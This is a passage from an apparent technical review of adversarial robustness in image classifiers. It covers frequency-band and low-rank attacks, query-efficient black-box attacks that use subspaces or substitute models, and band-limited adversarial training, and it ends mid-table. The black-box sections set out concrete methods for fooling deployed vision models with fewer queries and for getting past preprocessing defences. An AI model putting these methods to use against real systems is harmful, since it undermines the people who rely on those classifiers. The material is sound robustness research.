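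Sharma and colleagues did not settle whether low-frequency robustness is inherently hard to achieve or whether ordinary adversarial training rarely produces low-frequency perturbations. The improvement Maiya and colleagues measured favours the second explanation. Training on band-limited perturbations can test it more directly.

### Recent frequency-based attacks on robust models

Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026), in *Frame the adversary*, criticise frequency attacks that rely on a hand-picked mask. They argue that an ℓ∞ budget doesn't fit the structure of the frequency domain. The leak from the sign step is an example of this mismatch. The attacks they describe also compute the gradient after masking the whole perturbed image, so the attacker optimises against a filtered image. FreqMask avoids this problem by filtering only the perturbation.

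Their own attack uses Gabor patterns, which are waves confined to a small part of the image. It allows every perturbation δ with δᵀMδ ≤ ε², where the matrix M weights the patterns so that redundant ones do not dominate. The allowed perturbations form an ellipsoid in pixel space instead of a cube or a ball. They computed each perturbation on one model and tested it on others, including robust models from RobustBench. The table gives average success rates on the other models.

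| Attack | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, robust | CIFAR-100, standard | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 33.6% | 30.9% | 90.1% | 44.4% |
| Fourier PGD | 32.8% | 32.1% | 74.2% | 46.0% |
| Gabor attack | 74.5% | 63.4% | 96.5% | 85.1% |

AutoAttack and Fourier PGD, an earlier attack with a mask on Fourier components, had the same ℓ∞ budget, 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-100. Between robust models, Fourier PGD transferred better than AutoAttack by only one or two percentage points. Between standard models, it transferred worse. Both differences are in the same direction as in 2019, but they don't isolate the effect of low frequencies, because masks on Fourier components can be random.

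The Gabor attack's much larger lead is hard to interpret because Kouni and colleagues matched the budgets by volume, giving the attack's ellipsoid the same volume as the ℓ∞ cube. If the ellipsoid were a ball, its ℓ2 budget on CIFAR-100 would be about 0.84, well above the usual 0.5 for images of that size. A single pixel value could then change by 84% of its range, compared with 3% in the cube. A stretched ellipsoid allows even larger changes in some directions. This looser limit could explain much of the lead. Running an ordinary ℓ2 attack with the same volume would show how much the Gabor patterns add. The attack spreads over many frequencies, so its success is not evidence that either low or high frequencies are more effective.

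Low-frequency and high-frequency attacks succeed at similar rates against models that answer questions about images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of 79% for low-frequency PGD and 82% for high-frequency PGD on 400 examples at 8/255.

### Filtering a finished attack

Many studies run an ordinary attack and then filter the result or measure its spectrum. This is a different test from confining the attack to a frequency band from the start, and it generally gives a lower estimate of how strong perturbations in that band can be.

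A filter test would make low frequencies look much less dangerous than they are because, like a gradient truncated to low rank without rescaling, the filtered perturbation uses only part of the budget. If a linear model's gradient has 36% of its energy at low frequencies, the low-frequency part of an ordinary ℓ2 attack contributes 36% of the rise in the loss, but an attacker who uses the whole budget at low frequencies reaches 60% of the full strength.

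Another problem arises when researchers filter the attacked image instead of the perturbation alone, because this also removes part of the picture. Maiya and colleagues point out that researchers can blur an image to remove its high frequencies but cannot fairly remove its low frequencies, since these carry much of the information about what the image shows.

In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran filter and swap tests. In the filter test, they kept only the Fourier components of clean and attacked images below a cutoff frequency, then gradually raised the cutoff. With only the lowest frequencies, standard convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 had nearly the same accuracy on clean and attacked images. As the researchers added higher frequencies, accuracy on attacked images rose to about 40% and then fell to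 zero, while accuracy on clean images kept rising.

The swap test combines the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean version, or the reverse. Because the transform is linear, the result is the clean image plus either the low- or high-frequency part of the perturbation. The clean image stays intact, so this is a much better test than blurring. On a standard ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation caused most of the damage, while on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, the low and middle frequencies did. This agrees with the reversal Maiya and colleagues found when they restricted attacks to individual frequency bands.

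### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other, gave a different result in the filter test. Chen and colleagues tested three transformers on CIFAR-10 and found that even when only the lowest frequencies remained, accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. They saw the same tendency on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet and with four kinds of attack. They conclude that attacks on transformers work through low and middle frequencies, while attacks on convolutional networks work through middle and high frequencies.

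*Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) reports a similar contrast on ImageNet. Perturbations against a ResNet-50 were mostly high-frequency, while those against the transformers ViT-B and Swin-B were mainly at middle to low frequencies. This evidence is weaker because it comes from the spectra of one example image, and in some cases the attack also changed the strength and position of the image's waves.

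These results seem to contradict Maiya and colleagues, who found low to middle frequencies most important for convolutional networks on both TinyImageNet and ImageNet. The type of test may explain part of the disagreement. A finished perturbation can have most of its energy at high frequencies because high-frequency patterns far outnumber low-frequency ones, even if each has less effect than a typical low-frequency pattern. The studies also divide the spectrum differently, so "middle" in one may overlap with "high" in another. Attacking convolutional networks and transformers within the same frequency bands, with the same dataset and budget, would show how much the architecture matters.

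### The spectra of perturbations against robust models

Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, measured the average spectrum of 20-step PGD perturbations under ℓ∞ budgets. On CIFAR-10, perturbations against the adversarially trained model had relatively less high-frequency energy than those against the standard model. On ImageNet, the standard model depended less on high frequencies than the one on CIFAR-10, but still had the strongest middle-frequency component of the models compared.

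This fits the claim that the dataset matters, but the standard ImageNet model was a vision transformer, so its architecture could also have reduced the high-frequency share. Huang and colleagues scaled each spectrum to the same maximum, which allows comparisons of shape but not of total strength in a band. Taking the sign of the gradient also adds high frequencies, so the spectrum of an ℓ∞ perturbation differs somewhat from the gradient's.

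If robust models are more sensitive to low frequencies, pushing a model toward low frequencies might make it robust. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They began with 11 convolutional networks. Seven had been trained both to classify ImageNet pictures and to match activity recorded in different areas of the human visual cortex, and the other four were controls. Matching the later visual areas had made networks more robust to PGD.

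For each network, Shao and colleagues measured how the energy of successful PGD perturbations was distributed across frequencies. In every network, the energy rose toward high frequencies. That alone is not very informative, because the measurement adds up all patterns of similar frequency, and there are more patterns at higher frequencies. In a 224×224 image, about three-quarters of the patterns up to 112 cycles per image are in the top octave (56 to 112 cycles), so white noise would also have most of its energy there.

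Differences between the networks are more informative, because every network has the same number of patterns in each octave. Robustness went with a larger share of perturbation energy in some octaves and a smaller share in others:

| Frequency, in cycles per image | Rank correlation with robustness |
|---|---|
| below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The correlations alternate in sign, so a simple shift from high to low frequencies does not describe how the more robust networks differ. The strongest correlation is for a middle band that human object recognition relies on heavily. The pattern also appeared with ℓ2 attacks, so the sign step did not create it. However, 11 related networks are a small sample, and a correlation cannot show that the change in frequencies caused the robustness.

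Shao and colleagues therefore trained new networks to rely on particular frequency bands. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the positions of the waves outside the chosen band, which destroys the useful structure there. Training networks to rely on the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Low-frequency training improved robustness only modestly, even though it changed which frequencies the networks relied on much more than matching brain activity had.

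## Low-dimensional search when the attacker sees only the model's outputs

Restricting the perturbation to low frequencies or any other subspace can only weaken a white-box attack that already searches well. A black-box attacker, however, must estimate gradients from the model's outputs on slightly altered images, and for a fixed number of queries the estimate gets noisier as the number of dimensions grows. According to *AutoZOOM* (2018), the error bound for a common class of gradient-free methods is proportional to √(d/T) after T steps in d dimensions. Cutting the dimensions to a sixteenth therefore cuts the steps needed to reach the same error bound to a sixteenth. This can help the attacker considerably even if the smaller space leaves out most of the gradient.

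### How many queries a smaller space saves

Suppose the attacker sees the model's scores and uses B queries to estimate the gradient at one image. For each query, the attacker adds a small change in a random direction and measures how much the loss rises, which gives the gradient's component in that direction. If the B directions are perpendicular, the estimate is the part of the gradient in their span, which has on average B/d of the gradient's squared norm. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is then about √(B/d), and a step along the estimate keeps that fraction of the full first-order strength.

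Now let the attacker draw directions only from a k-dimensional subspace that contains a share s of the gradient's energy. The queries capture B/k of that share, so the cosine is about

√(s·B/k), for B up to k

After k queries the attacker knows the part of the gradient that lies in the subspace, and the cosine stays at √s. When queries are few, the restriction multiplies the attack's strength by √(s·d/k). For a white-box attacker the factor is √s, which is never more than 1. The black-box attacker gains whenever s exceeds k/d, which happens when the subspace holds a larger share of the gradient's energy than of the dimensions. A random subspace holds about k/d of the energy, so it gives no gain.

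For an ImageNet model with 150,528 inputs, the cosines for two subspaces of 9,408 dimensions, a sixteenth of the total, would be:

| Queries per estimate | Full space | Random subspace | Subspace with a quarter of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Restricting the perturbation to the subspace in the last column halves a white-box attacker's strength but doubles a black-box attacker's for up to 9,408 queries. For a single gradient estimate, the unrestricted search catches up at s·d queries, here about 37,600, which is more than most black-box attackers can make.

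Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, derive almost the same formula for an attacker who sees only the predicted label. Each query then reveals only the sign of the component, which lowers the cosine by a further factor of about 0.8. In their experiments, a subspace with a sixteenth of the dimensions could contain half of the gradient's length, or a quarter of its energy. With 100 queries per estimate, the cosine doubles from about 0.02 to 0.04. (They give 0.06, which is more than their own formula allows.)

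A larger subspace can capture more of the gradient, but it spreads the queries over more dimensions. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation*, prove that an optimal dimension exists. Their attack looks for this dimension by starting with a small subspace and enlarging it as long as this produces smaller perturbations on a validation set after 1,000 queries.

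### Low frequencies

The simplest choice of subspace, low frequencies, requires no knowledge of any model. Guo and colleagues first measured how a low-frequency limit affects a white-box attack by running the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet images inside subspaces of several sizes. The norms below are root mean squares, converted from the reported pixel errors.

| Dimensions | Attack success rate | ℓ2 norm |
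|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 100% | 2.0 |
| 2,352 | 100% | 3.2 |
| 588 | 95.5% | 4.9 |
| 147 | 56.0% | 4.8 |

With 2,352 dimensions, the perturbations were 58% longer. In the linear model, this means a 64th of the dimensions held about 40% of the gradient's energy, so an equally good gradient estimate should take roughly 25 times fewer queries.

The measured savings were much smaller. Guo and colleagues tested two attacks on 1,000 images each. The boundary attack starts from a misclassified image and moves it toward the original by random steps, keeping only those that leave it misclassified. Restricting the search to fewer dimensions cut its median number of queries from 4,020 to 1,128. The second attack, NES, estimates gradients from the model's scores, and in this test it had to produce a particular wrong class. Searching a quarter of the dimensions, which could reduce queries by a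 factor of four at most, cut its median from 22,389 to 12,444.

Even the boundary attack's 3.6-fold reduction in queries overstates the effect of restricting the perturbation to low frequencies. Guo and colleagues gave the low-frequency version a fixed step size, so it made one query per iteration, while the unrestricted version made two. The restriction reduced the number of iterations by a factor of only about 1.8.

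The restriction does little to hinder these black-box attacks because they stop at perturbations much larger than the smallest that would work. The boundary attack counted as successful once the ℓ2 norm fell to 12.3, about six times the norm that the unrestricted white-box attack needed. For most images, even the 588-dimensional subspace contained much smaller adversarial perturbations.

The best subspace size varies between images, so the attack runs several sizes in parallel and repeatedly drops the worse half. Larger subspaces improved quickly and then stalled, while smaller ones improved more slowly but ended with smaller perturbations. This is the reverse of what the simple calculation predicts, possibly because the boundary attack never estimates a gradient.

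Low frequencies also help when a defence processes the image before classification. The unrestricted boundary attack made no progress against JPEG compression or a reduction to three bits per colour value, because these defences removed much of the fine detail in its random steps. The low-frequency version still reduced the average perturbation to about the success threshold within 30,000 queries.

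### Singular vectors of a substitute model

An attacker with access to a substitute model can use it to choose search directions for each image. *Adversarial Eigen Attack on Black-Box Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2020) introduces an attack of this kind, called EigenBA. Like the universal attack of Khrulkov and Oseledets, EigenBA uses the leading right singular vectors of a hidden layer's Jacobian, but it computes them separately for each image, from a 512-output layer of the substitute model. Zhou and colleagues assume that the target's output depends on the image through the same layer but in an unknown way, with every direction in the layer equally likely to matter. Under that assumption, they prove that the leading K singular vectors are the best K directions to try.

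The attack tries the vectors one at a time. It subtracts a small multiple of the vector from the image, and if the correct class's probability does not fall, it tries adding the multiple instead. It keeps whichever change lowers that probability. After 100 vectors on ImageNet, or 50 on CIFAR-10, it recomputes the Jacobian at the new image, which updates the search space.

The comparison used 1,000 images per dataset, and at least 98% of attacks succeeded in every row. SimBA is the same add-or-subtract search without a substitute model.

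| Directions tried | ImageNet queries | ImageNet ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 queries | CIFAR-10 ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel directions (SimBA) | 1,519 | 3.96 | 471 | 0.58 |
| Cosine patterns (SimBA-DCT) | 1,056 | 3.08 | 440 | 0.58 |
| Gradients of randomly chosen layer outputs | 843 | 3.65 | 135 | 0.52 |
| Leading singular vectors (EigenBA) | 518 | 3.62 | 99 | 0.47 |

On ImageNet, EigenBA needed half as many queries as SimBA-DCT, but its perturbations were 17% longer, so part of the saving may come from taking larger steps. The CIFAR-10 result is easier to interpret because both the query count and the perturbation length fell, even though the substitute model was trained on CIFAR-100. The last two rows use the same substitute model, so the difference between them shows how much choosing the leading singular vectors helps.

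The cosine patterns barely helped on CIFAR-10, where Zhou and colleagues got the best results by including all 32×32 frequencies. This fits the finding that standard CIFAR-10 models are most vulnerable to high-frequency perturbations.

### A space learned from a reference model's gradients

Liu and colleagues learn the search space in advance. They compute a reference model's gradients on an auxiliary set of images, usually 9,000, and weight each gradient by a map of the pixels that mattered to the model's decision. They then train an autoencoder to compress and reconstruct the weighted gradients. During the attack, the decoder turns short random vectors into image-sized directions, which replace the random directions of an existing black-box attack.

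The main tests used DenseNet-121 as the reference model and 100 correctly classified images for each dataset and target model, plus another 1,000 ImageNet images for the vision transformer. Liu and colleagues recorded the smallest successful perturbation that each attack found. The table shows the median ℓ2 norms of these perturbations, without and with the learned space, for three attacks that use only the model's predicted labels. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA) estimates the gradient at the decision boundary, steps along it, and then moves back toward the original image.

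| Attack | ImageNet, transformer | ImageNet, EfficientNet | CUB-200 birds | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSJA | 1.63 → 1.07 | 2.05 → 1.40 | 2.64 → 0.82 | 2.94 → 2.51 |
| Sign-Opt | 5.57 → 1.71 | 5.32 → 2.46 | 3.05 → 0.55 | 3.09 → 2.23 |
| RamBoAttack | 1.88 → 1.10 | 2.05 → 1.32 | 2.53 → 1.04 | 2.73 → 1.79 |
| HSJA, chosen class | 4.14 → 2.78 | 6.50 → 5.84 | 9.14 → 3.64 | 9.62 → 6.63 |

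The learned space helped in all 16 comparisons. On CUB-200, it cut the number of queries HSJA needed to fool the model on a third of the images from about 10,000 to fewer than 1,000.

Bandits, an attack that uses the model's scores and carries its gradient estimate over from step to step, had the largest absolute drop. Restricting it to the learned space lowered its median from 11.18 to about 2.7 on CUB-200 and from 10.55 to about 4.0 on ImageNet. But unrestricted HSJA, which uses only labels, already reached 2.64 on CUB-200. Unrestricted Bandits did about four times worse there despite having more information, so its search must have stopped far from the optimum, and the learned space only brought it to about the level of unrestricted HSJA.

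Liu and colleagues ran each attack until it seemed close to converging, but the unrestricted searches must have stopped before finding the strongest perturbations. These results therefore measure how well each search worked, not how strong the perturbations in each space can be.

### Robust models

Liu and colleagues also ran HSJA on four defended models. Each model's accuracy starts at 100% because they attacked only images it had classified correctly.

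| Defence | Budget | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, learned space |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES adversarial training, CUB-200 | ℓ2 2 | 74% | 24% |
| Defensive distillation, CUB-200 | ℓ2 2 | 57% | 28% |
| Adversarial training at 4/255, ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 58% | 47% |
| Adversarial training at 8/255, ImageNet | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 76% | 59% |

The most dramatic result is the weakest evidence about robust models. Liu and colleagues trained the TRADES model to resist ℓ2 perturbations of up to 5, yet the median perturbation that fooled it was 0.88, barely above the 0.82 for the standard CUB-200 model. Either the training gave little robustness or the training and the attack measured perturbations on different pixel scales. Defensive distillation is not adversarial training, and other researchers had already broken it. The two ImageNet models are better evidence, and the learned space lowered their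 accuracy by 11 and 17 percentage points.

### When the reference model or data do not match

To test how closely the attacker's resources must match the target, Liu and colleagues replaced the auxiliary ImageNet images with Caltech-101, a smaller collection of everyday objects. Against the ImageNet transformer, the median perturbation norm was then 1.24 with ResNet-50 as the reference model, 1.32 with DenseNet-121 and 1.43 with Inception V3. It was 1.63 for unrestricted HSJA and 1.07 for DenseNet-121 with ImageNet images. Changing the images therefore removed almost half of DenseNet-121's gain over unrestricted HSJA, and the norm also depended on the reference model. On EfficientNet, changing the images did not reduce the gain.

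The mismatch between these models is not severe. The target was trained on ImageNet, as public versions of all three reference models usually are, and Liu and colleagues don't report using other versions.

They tried a wider range of images in attacks on a CUB-200 model trained from scratch, where unrestricted HSJA reached 1.81. The median was 0.58 with auxiliary ImageNet images, 0.64 with Caltech-101, 0.75 with celebrity faces and 0.79 with cars. Even gradients computed on faces gave most of the benefit against a bird classifier. The decoder must therefore learn something fairly general from them, which may well be a preference for smooth patterns.

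A poor substitute model can evidently be worse than none. Zhou and colleagues began with an exact copy of the CIFAR-10 target as the substitute and set a growing share of its weights to zero. With the intact copy, EigenBA needed 88 queries on average. With half of the weights set to zero, it needed 700, more than the 440 that SimBA-DCT needed without a substitute, and its perturbations were twice as long. They also reduced the step size from 0.08 to 0.03, which would raise the number of queries by itself but doesn't explain the longer perturbations.

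### Whether low dimension explains the gain

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to the low rank of adversarial perturbations. But their attack does not limit matrix rank, because a decoder with few inputs can still produce full-rank perturbations.

The decoder also doesn't confine the attack to a low-dimensional subspace, because it is non-linear. A decoder that maps a number v to the pair (v, v²) has a one-dimensional input, but its outputs for 1 and −1 are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), which span the plane. An attack that adds up many decoded directions can similarly leave the surface of possible outputs. Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this problem by taking only small steps around one point, where a decoder is nearly linear.

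The size of the decoder's input is unclear. The encoder halves the image's height and width four times, from 224×224 to 14×14, but Liu and colleagues don't state how many channels the result has. With 768 channels, the decoder's input would have as many numbers as the original image.

A decoder can also help without reducing the dimension. The analysis by Zhang and colleagues includes a factor for how strongly the decoder stretches its outputs along the true gradient compared with other directions. If training on reference gradients makes the decoder produce likely attack directions more often, each query becomes more informative.

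Yan, Guo and Zhang (2019) ran the clearest control in *Subspace Attack*, restricting the Bandits attack to random subspaces on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. With 2,000 of the 3,072 dimensions, it failed on about 10% of images, roughly the same as in the full space, and going from 500 to 2,000 dimensions barely changed the results. This agrees with the calculation that a random subspace saves no queries. When they instead used the gradients of up to nine reference models as directions, recomputed at every step, the attack failed much less often than with the same number of random directions. The target model's true gradient also lay closer to the span of those gradients than to the span of the random directions.

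Another experiment used five reference models throughout and varied only how much they had learned. The medians and means are calculated over successful attacks on a standard CIFAR-10 model.

| Training images for the reference models | Mean queries | Median queries | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 519 | 48 | 9.6% |
| 10,000 | 239 | 16 | 3.2% |
| 50,000 (the target's own training set) | 59 | 12 | 1.4% |

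The mean number of queries fell almost ninefold while the number of directions stayed the same, so the improvement must come from information in the reference models. The approach also worked on an ImageNet model trained against single-step perturbations, where the median fell from 270 queries to 96 even though the reference models had standard training.

Li, Xu and colleagues compared three subspaces of 9,408 dimensions each, built from low frequencies, enlarged coarse grids, and the principal components of 280,000 reference gradients. They ran HSJA with each subspace on 50 pairs of ImageNet images. After 10,000 queries, the perturbation's ℓ2 norm was below about 12.3 in 76%, 74% and 74% of attacks respectively, compared with 50% for unrestricted HSJA. The reference gradients gave no advantage over smoothness here, perhaps because a single linear subspace for all images discards most of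 the information a reference model provides about each one.

Their principal components worked much better than those of Liu and colleagues, probably because they were computed from far more gradients. The failure of Liu and colleagues' components therefore doesn't show that a non-linear space is necessary. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Projection Based Gradient Estimation for Query Efficient Blackbox Attacks*, had already trained several kinds of decoder on reference gradients and found that linear and non-linear spaces each did better under some conditions.

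Liu and colleagues did not test a random or a low-frequency space of the same dimension as their decoder's input. The low-frequency space would be the more useful comparison, since theory and experiment suggest that a random one would give no gain. An untrained decoder of the same design would also be a useful comparison, because its layers enlarge a coarse grid and may favour smooth patterns even before it is trained on any gradients.

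## Adversarial training with low-rank or band-limited perturbations

A defender can also train a model to withstand restricted perturbations. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, this might save memory, preserve more accuracy on clean images, or protect against attacks that the ordinary method misses. In experiments so far, models generally resisted the kind of perturbation they were trained on, but their resistance to other kinds varied widely. Most of the evidence comes from perturbations restricted by frequency band or nuclear norm, and very little comes from perturbations with a fixed rank limit.

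### The restricted training objective

Ordinary adversarial training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average worst-case loss over the training images:

minimise over θ: the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in S

Restricted training has the same form but replaces S with a subset T, such as the perturbations in S that use only low frequencies or have rank at most r:

minimise over θ: the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ in T

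Because T is part of S, the restricted objective is a lower bound on the full one. Reducing it need not reduce the full worst-case loss, whereas reducing an upper bound eventually would. A model can reach a restricted loss close to zero while perturbations outside T still fool it on every image.

The same problem arises when the allowed set is complete but the training attack explores very little of it. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with the single-step attack FGSM at a budget of 8/255 had 84.89% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. Two variants that add noise before the step reached 36% and 42%. Plain FGSM training reached 61.58% at a budget of 4/255, so training with a narrow attack doesn't always fail.

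### A linear example

Suppose every image is a mix of a smooth pattern and a fine pattern, in amounts (3, 1) for one class and (−3, −1) for the other. A linear model with weights (w1, w2) predicts the class from the sign of its score. Fix the length of the weight vector at one, so that training can't lower the loss just by scaling up the scores. If the training attacker can change only the smooth pattern, by up to ε, the worst-case margin is

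3w1 + w2 − ε|w1|

For a training budget ε below 3, the best weights on the smooth and fine patterns are proportional to (3 − ε, 1). As ε grows, the weights shift toward the fine pattern, which the training attacker can't change. At ε = 3, the weight on the smooth pattern is zero.

The table shows the length of the smallest perturbation that fools the trained model when an attacker can change both patterns.

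| Training budget | Trained on smooth perturbations | Trained on fine perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

Unrestricted adversarial training would keep the weights proportional to (3, 1) and the distance at 3.16. Training on smooth perturbations with a budget of 3 protects the model against smooth perturbations of any length, but a fine perturbation of length 1 is then enough to fool it. Training on fine perturbations does little harm, because the smooth pattern alone separates the classes well. The damage therefore depends on how much useful signal lies in the directions that training discourages the model from using.

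Xie, He and Fang (2026) prove a more general version in *TaFD*. They require the gradient g to have an inner product of at least C with some task-relevant direction u, so the smallest ℓ2 norm g can have is C/‖u‖. If g must also be perpendicular to a subspace V, its norm must be at least C divided by the distance from u to V. In the example, u is (3, 1) and its distance from the smooth direction is 1, so requiring g to be perpendicular to that direction makes the smallest possible gradient √10 times as long. An unrestricted attack on a linear model becomes stronger by the same factor.

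The theorem compares the best possible models with and without the constraint. A standard network's gradient may be far longer than the minimum, and restricted training could then shorten it in every direction, including those outside V. Experiments are needed to determine whether it does.

### What a rank limit leaves unprotected

On a linear model, the best rank-r attack is at least √(r/R) times as strong as the best unrestricted attack of the same ℓ2 norm, where R is the full rank. A linear model that withstands every rank-r perturbation of norm ε therefore also withstands every perturbation of norm ε√(r/R), regardless of rank. For rank-three perturbations of a 32×32 channel, this guarantee covers norms up to 31% of the training budget ε. Robustness to perturbations within a fixed subspace, such as a frequency band, gives no such guarantee for perturbations outside it.

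Training against low-rank perturbations could still leave a model vulnerable to full-rank ones. Suppose a horizontal line and a diagonal line are equally useful for telling two classes apart. A rank-three attacker is as strong as a full-rank attacker against weights shaped like the horizontal line, but only 31% as strong against weights shaped like the diagonal one. Training against the rank-three attacker would shift the weights toward the diagonal, which a full-rank attacker could exploit. No published experiment seems to have tested whether this happens in deep networks.

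### Training on frequency bands

Maiya and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on band-limited training. They divided the spectrum into four equal bands and trained ResNet-18 models on perturbations from one band at a time, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. They then trained 64 more models per dataset, each on perturbations at a single frequency, and attacked every model at every frequency.

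Models did well against attacks at the frequencies they had trained on, including low ones. Models trained at middle or high frequencies also withstood attacks over a fairly broad range of frequencies, while those trained at low frequencies withstood a narrower range. Maiya and colleagues present these results as heatmaps, without stating accuracies.

The linear example may explain the difference. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so a model that becomes less sensitive to fine detail can still classify images by their strong, smooth patterns. A model that becomes less sensitive to smooth patterns must rely more on fine detail, which is weaker and can be overwhelmed by a small perturbation. This explanation fits ImageNet better than CIFAR-10, where models lose little accuracy when their training images lack most of their low frequencies.

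Leakage from the sign step doesn't explain the difference as well. In the earlier four-pixel example, about 15% of the energy leaked from the slow pattern to the fastest one, and the same share leaks back. The leakage may therefore have widened protection for all the models, but there is no obvious reason for it to favour those trained at high frequencies.

The heatmaps also don't show how well the models would resist an unrestricted attack. A model can resist every frequency separately and still be vulnerable to a combination. If a linear model's gradient has equal energy at all 64 frequencies, a single-frequency ℓ2 attack has an eighth of the full attack's strength. An unrestricted attacker can also concentrate on the least protected frequencies. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports evidence that white-box attacks do this. It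 filtered perturbations into frequency bands, added each part to clean images and measured the errors.

### Clean accuracy and robustness

Maiya and colleagues ran two further experiments that kept the whole spectrum but gave its parts different weights. Both used free adversarial training, which saves time by using each gradient computation to update both the model and the perturbation.

One experiment weighted the four frequency bands unequally, at ε/4, ε/3, ε/2 and ε. The model whose weights favoured low frequencies behaved most like one trained on ordinary PGD perturbations, with higher robustness but lower clean accuracy. Favouring high frequencies gave better clean accuracy on TinyImageNet and ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10. Maiya and colleagues conclude that a robust model needs adversarial training only at the frequencies that matter most. The experiment doesn't establish this, because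 even the least favoured band still had a weight of ε/4.

The other experiment varied a single parameter λ between the lower and upper halves of the spectrum. The training attack took the step

λ · α · sign(low-frequency gradient) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(high-frequency gradient)

so a larger λ put more weight on low frequencies. Maiya and colleagues trained ten models per dataset. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, raising λ generally lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, but on ImageNet robust accuracy fell steeply at λ = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, it rose at first and then fell steeply.

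They attribute the drops in robustness to neglected frequencies. High frequencies matter for robustness on CIFAR-10, and a large λ gives them little weight. On ImageNet, the important frequencies range from low to middle, and some of the middle ones lie in the upper half of the spectrum. These drops are the best evidence that band-limited training can leave a model vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, training mainly on low frequencies made the models less robust overall, even though ordinary adversarially trained models are most vulnerable at those frequencies.

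The parameter λ also changes the step size. Where the two signs agree, a pixel moves by α, but where they disagree, it moves by only |2λ − 1|α. At λ = 0.5, pixels where the signs disagree don't move. Part of the variation at middle values of λ may therefore come from a weaker training attack. Comparisons between λ and 1 − λ, such as 0.9 and 0.1, avoid this problem because the step sizes match.

### Training on low-frequency noise

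*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reported mixed results on whether training on low-frequency perturbations gives robustness at those frequencies. Maiya and colleagues contrast their own results with that paper's, but describe it as having found no such robustness.

One experiment aimed to make a CIFAR-10 model robust to fog, one of the artificial corruptions in the CIFAR-10-C benchmark. The fog corruption has most of its energy at low frequencies. The experiment measured its typical strength at each frequency and added random noise with the same strengths to the training images. The table shows accuracy on foggy images.

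| Fog severity | Standard training | Training with fog-like noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

The noise made the model much worse on fog. But it also made the model more robust to perturbations along individual low-frequency waves, which is the kind of protection Maiya and colleagues say was missing. The two papers therefore agree that low-frequency training can help at low frequencies. The failure on fog shows that two perturbations with the same average spectrum can affect a model very differently. Fog has structure that noise made of independent random waves lacks.

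The training methods also differ in how strong their perturbations are. Noise points in a random direction, whereas Maiya and colleagues searched for the perturbation that raised the loss most. For a linear model whose gradient lies in a k-dimensional band, random noise in that band typically changes the output by only 1/√k as much as the best perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm. With the lowest 8×8 frequencies in three colour channels, k is 192, so noise has about 7% of the effect. Resistance to low-frequency noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to an optimised attack. Yin and colleagues did not run such an attack on their fog-noise model.

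One suggested reason that low frequencies are harder to protect is that natural images depend on them so heavily. A model can learn to ignore fine detail more easily than broad shapes and shading. This is consistent with the later experiments, where low-frequency training gave narrower protection.

Ordinary adversarial training can even make a model less accurate under large perturbations at the lowest frequencies. On the CIFAR-10-C fog images, averaged over severities, Yin and colleagues' standard model had 90.0% accuracy and their adversarially trained model had 72.6%. On Gaussian blur, which mainly removes high frequencies, the standard model had 72.7% and the adversarially trained model had 82.1%. The adversarially trained model's lower accuracy on clean images, 87.3% compared with 96.3%, explains part of its loss on fog but not all of it. These corruptions are far larger than the perturbations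 used in adversarial training, so allowing the training perturbations to use any frequency did not ensure protection against them.

### Training under a nuclear-norm budget

Kazemi and colleagues trained models on perturbations from their Frank–Wolfe attack. These perturbations tend to be close to rank one, so this is the closest published experiment to low-rank adversarial training. They compared a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10 with two models trained on ordinary PGD perturbations.

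| Training perturbations | Clean | Nuclear attack, radius 1 | Nuclear attack, radius 1.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ2 0.5 | AutoAttack, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, radius 1.5 | 79.6% | 42.8% | 28.2% | 54.6% | 50.1% |
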